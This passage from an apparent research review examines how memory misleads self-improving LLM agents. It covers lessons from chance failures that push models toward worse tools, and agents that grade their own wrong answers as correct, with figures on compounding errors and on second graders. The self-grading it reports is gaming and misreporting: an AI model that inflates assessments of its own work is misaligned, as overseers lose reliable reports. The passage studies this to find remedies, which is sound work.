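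Three sample lessons that changed a model's choice advised switching tools after an error during a run. The model reading the lesson then applied this advice to its first choice in the next run. ReasoningBank's instructions for failures may encourage such advice, because the writer is told to explain why the run failed and how to prevent the failure. Nakayashiki tried two changes. Asking the writer to judge the decision by what was known beforehand lowered the rate of worse choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using one set of instructions for successes and failures, with the option to recommend no change, lowered it to 3.1%. Neither made much difference for Mistral Large 4. The study did not test whether these changes would stop an agent from learning that a tool really had broken.

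This is direct evidence that a chance outcome can enter an agent's stored experience and worsen its next decision. The result is closer to replaying a single unlucky experience than to hindsight relabelling. It is not evidence of bias from relabelling, because nobody changed the goal and the effect was in the opposite direction. Relabelling makes lucky successes look too reliable, but here a lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect.

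The effect may also be small in practice. If the better tool fails 15% of the time and each lesson affects only the next run, an agent with a switching rate of 11.6% would use the worse tool in about 1.7% of runs. Lessons that accumulate could do more harm or less. The experiment tested one lesson at a time, and the models named a tool without running it. It also had no memory item that repeated the failure without giving advice, so the repetition may account for part of the effect. Nobody has replicated the study, and its reviewers were language models.

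### Wrong answers graded as correct

An agent's memory can also mislead it even when no chance events are involved. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini et al., 2026) studied agents that store their answers with grades they assign themselves. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 31% of its own wrong answers as correct, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4 and 54% for GPT-5.4-mini.

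An inflated grade matters more if the agent favours memories with high grades. Suppose the agent's memory holds 90 correct answers graded 1 and 10 wrong answers, and the chance of retrieving an answer is proportional to e^(2 × grade). If the wrong answers are graded 0, they make up about 1.5% of retrievals. If they are also graded 1, they make up 10%. Even an agent that retrieves memories by topic alone may trust a wrong answer more because of its inflated grade.

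Errors can then compound, because an agent that relies on wrong memories makes more mistakes and stores some of those as correct. Asadolahi and colleagues modelled this loop and estimated, on a benchmark of database questions, that the agent's error rate rises by 0.38 percentage points for each percentage point of wrong answers among its trusted memories. If the agent starts with an error rate of 40% and accepts 50% of its wrong answers and 90% of its correct ones, 27% of its trusted memories would be wrong without feedback. With feedback, the model predicts that this share would rise until it settles at about 41%.

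Adding a second grader helps only if it recognises correct answers and makes different mistakes from the first. The table shows how several graders performed on Claude Haiku 4.5's memories. Before any correction, the stored grades had a correlation of 0.22 with whether the answers were correct.

| Second grader | Correlation of its grades with correctness | Correlation of its errors with the original inflation | Correlation of stored grades with correctness after correction |
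|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as a hostile judge | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Checker that looks up evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

When all three GPT-5.4 models agreed, they were right only 21% of the time, so agreement between models is not always a sign of accuracy. AgentHER relies on such agreement to accept a label, but human raters confirmed most of its labels.

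The inflated grades resemble overestimation in Q-learning more closely than hindsight bias, because in both cases the agent tends to choose what it overvalues. A wrong answer to a factual question is wrong every time, so accurate grading would fix the inflation, whereas hindsight bias remains even when every label is accurate.

Memory still helped when the grades were inflated. On the database benchmark, the agent answered 52.4% of questions correctly without memory and 54.0% with self-graded memory. Lowering the grades of answers that a separate check flagged as probably wrong raised accuracy to 56.9%.
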